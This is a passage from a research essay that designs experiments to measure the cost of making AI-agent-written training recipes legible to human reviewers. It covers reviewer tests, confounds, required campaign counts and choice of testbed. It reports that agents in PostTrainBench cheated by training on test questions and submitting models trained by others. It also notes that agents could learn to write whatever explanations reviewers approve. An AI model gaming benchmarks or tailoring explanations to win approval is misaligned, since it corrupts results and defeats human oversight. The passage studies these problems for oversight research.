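In a removal test, reviewers predict how the final score will change if someone deletes a component and retrains the model. They should also predict the effect of deleting two components together, because parts of a program can depend on each other. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents sped up scientific software. One change made a program 1.01 times as fast by itself, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. A reviewer who knows only what each line does would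 probably miss this interaction.

Someone who guessed "worse" every time would score well on this test, because agents keep the changes that seem to help. The test should therefore include some useless components. Finished recipes may already contain a few. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study of 693 training runs, which estimates that checking each change with a single run would let through about one in seven useless changes.

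In a fault test, researchers plant mistakes in copies of the recipe. Software engineers already do this to training code to test their debugging tools. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides 27 ways of altering a program, including changes to the loss function, the optimizer and the network's layers. Such alterations resemble many real mistakes. *TensorMutation* (2026) reports that 54 of 67 real faults reproduced in earlier work include a type that its 11 chosen alterations imitate. A planted fault should count only if it does harm. A suitable rule, used in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), is that accuracy must drop by a statistically significant amount after retraining. But a wrong loss function is easier to spot than a data filter that goes out of date as the model learns, so researchers would need to write some subtler faults by hand. They should also leave some copies intact,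 to identify reviewers who report faults that aren't there.

In the third test, reviewers who have studied the recipe on arithmetic problems predict how much of its advantage over the starting recipe will remain when it is used to train a model on chemistry questions. A reviewer who knows why the recipe works should be able to say which parts depend on the problems having short numerical answers.

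Even people who understand a recipe will get some forecasts wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 human experts tried to pick the better of two research ideas and were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. They saw only the ideas, so reviewers who can read the code may do better. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 269 changes to small machine-learning programs, with the code provided. The best model predicted the direction of the effect 82% of the time and explained about half of the variation in its size. Reviewers should therefore take the same tests on a familiar recipe written by people. If they predict that recipe's results well and those of the agents' recipe badly, the agents' recipe is probably the problem. If they do badly on both,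 the test may be too hard to measure understanding.

Agreement among reviewers can't replace these tests. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which of two versions of a web page had done better in real trials. They strongly agreed with each other but were right 48.5% of the time.

### What could spoil the result

If a run can start only after reviewers approve it, agents have a reason to write whatever gets approved. They could learn which explanations work from a shared record of past reviews, without further training. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help an AI forecaster by giving it a planned experiment with and without an AI-written explanation. In 72 experiments on predicting toxicity, the explanations made its repeated forecasts differ 64.5% less, but its average error hardly changed. Human reviewers might likewise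 become more consistent without becoming more accurate. To check, researchers could withhold the agents' explanations from some reviewers and compare the forecasts. Different people should set the final tests, and the agents should never see the questions.

The opposite problem is a starting recipe so simple that nobody needs opaque code to improve it. Agents have so far made most of their gains by recombining known methods. If all the teams do that, the three conditions will have similar scores. Legibility will then appear to cause no loss in performance, but this will be weak evidence about agents that can invent stranger methods. One safeguard is to run the experiment again with a starting recipe that includes an opaque part known to help, such as a neural network that chooses the training data. If the reviewed teams have to remove that part and the experiment still finds no loss, the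 experiment isn't sensitive enough.

The reviewed teams could even score higher than the others. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made agents follow a fixed workflow for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records, and their average score on a post-training benchmark rose from 23.21 to 26.94. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had agents build a menu of options and choose recipes from it, and scored 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the best rival method. Neither constraint required anyone to understand the code, so if review raises scores, the benefit may come from making agents plan and write things down. To test this, a fourth group of teams could write the same explanations and wait as long as the reviewed teams do, without anyone reading what they wrote.

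Cheating could bias the comparison the other way. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) caught agents training on the test questions and submitting models that somebody else had trained. Reviewers would presumably stop this in the reviewed condition. Unless researchers also disqualify it in the free condition, cheating will raise the scores there, and the difference will look like a legibility tax.

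Reviewers also get better with practice, so those who see the free teams' recipes first will find the reviewed teams' recipes easier. The recipes may have a lot in common, since all four of Zhou and colleagues' agents built on the same public dataset within an hour of starting. Each reviewer should take the final tests in a random order, with new faults each time. Some of the improvement would also happen at a company as its reviewers gained practice, so researchers could report the hours per change separately for the first and last weeks.

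### How many campaigns would it take?

A team's 200 training runs don't count as 200 independent results, because each one builds on the last. The unit that matters is the whole campaign, from the starting recipe to the final model. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of final scores between campaigns under the same condition, and $\delta$ the difference that researchers want to detect. The number of campaigns needed in each condition is about

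$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$.

PostTrainBench gives some idea of $\sigma$. An agent gets 10 hours on one H100 to train a small model for one benchmark, and a full run covers 28 model-benchmark pairs. Rank and colleagues repeated the full run three times for several agents.

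| Standard deviation between full runs | To detect 4 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4 per condition | 13 | 51 |
| 2.4 (GPT-5.4) | 6 | 23 | 91 |
| 4.5 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 20 | 80 | 318 |

Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, and the formula is slightly too optimistic when $n$ is very small. But newer agents vary by similar amounts on other work. In *Accelerate Bench*, the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Scoring the same programs again moved the result by only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation came from differences in what the agents tried, and testing the final models more thoroughly wouldn't remove it. By comparison, machine-learning researchers often average only 3 to 10 training runs, according to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep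 Learning* (2025).

If the standard deviation is 1.8, detecting the invented loss of 0.8 points would take 80 campaigns per condition. The invented delay of 20 days would be obvious after a handful of campaigns, even if delays varied by five days from one campaign to the next. A study of realistic size would probably measure the delay well but leave the loss of quality uncertain. It should then report the largest loss consistent with its data, and not treat an undetected difference as zero.

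Compute multiples are even harder to estimate precisely. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on up to eight tasks and estimated a multiple of 2.3 for the best model, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, distinguishing a multiple of 1.1 from 1 would take roughly 50 times as much data.

### Where to run it

The experiment can't use the tasks in *TasteVal*, because they are secret. Parameter Golf, Ning and colleagues' task with the 16 MB limit, is also a poor choice, because the limit discourages longer, clearer code.

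Small language-model recipes such as nanochat are the cheapest candidates. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents used 300-second runs on a single H100 to reduce one such recipe's prediction error from 0.995 to 0.978 bits per byte, with noise of 0.001 between runs. Dozens of campaigns per condition would be affordable, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* already covers 153 autonomous runs on a similar task. But these scripts are already easy to read, so a low tax on them would be unsurprising.

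PostTrainBench requires agents to build a pipeline from scratch, and they still have room to improve. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports scores of up to about 30, compared with 51 for the models' own developers. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $1,500 in chips and model use, so 13 free runs and 13 reviewed runs, enough to detect a 2-point difference, would cost about $39,000. The reviewers would cost much more. If they spent only three hours on each of the 364 pipelines in the reviewed condition, they would need 1,092 hours, which would cost $273,000 at the $10,000 a week assumed earlier.

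Zhou and colleagues' Athanor system is the closest to real post-training. One campaign used 3,086 chip-hours, at a cost of about $11,800, so 26 campaigns would cost about $307,000, not counting any review. Zhou and colleagues report only one campaign, so a few repeats would be needed first to find out how much the results vary. A large laboratory could manage this number of runs, since *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) involved 6,840 agent runs of about 10 hours each.

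Even a precise result at this scale wouldn't show whether the loss grows with the size of the training run, since two recipes that perform equally well on a small model can perform differently on a large one. It also wouldn't cover the code that spreads a frontier run over thousands of chips, where much of the hard-to-read engineering is.

Tests of understanding become harder to grade as training runs grow. To check a reviewer's prediction of what removing one component would do, the model has to be retrained without it. That costs a few dollars on PostTrainBench, but for a $100 million run it could cost another $100 million. Reviewers of a frontier pipeline would have to take the removal test on small versions of it, and could only assume that what they learned holds at full size.
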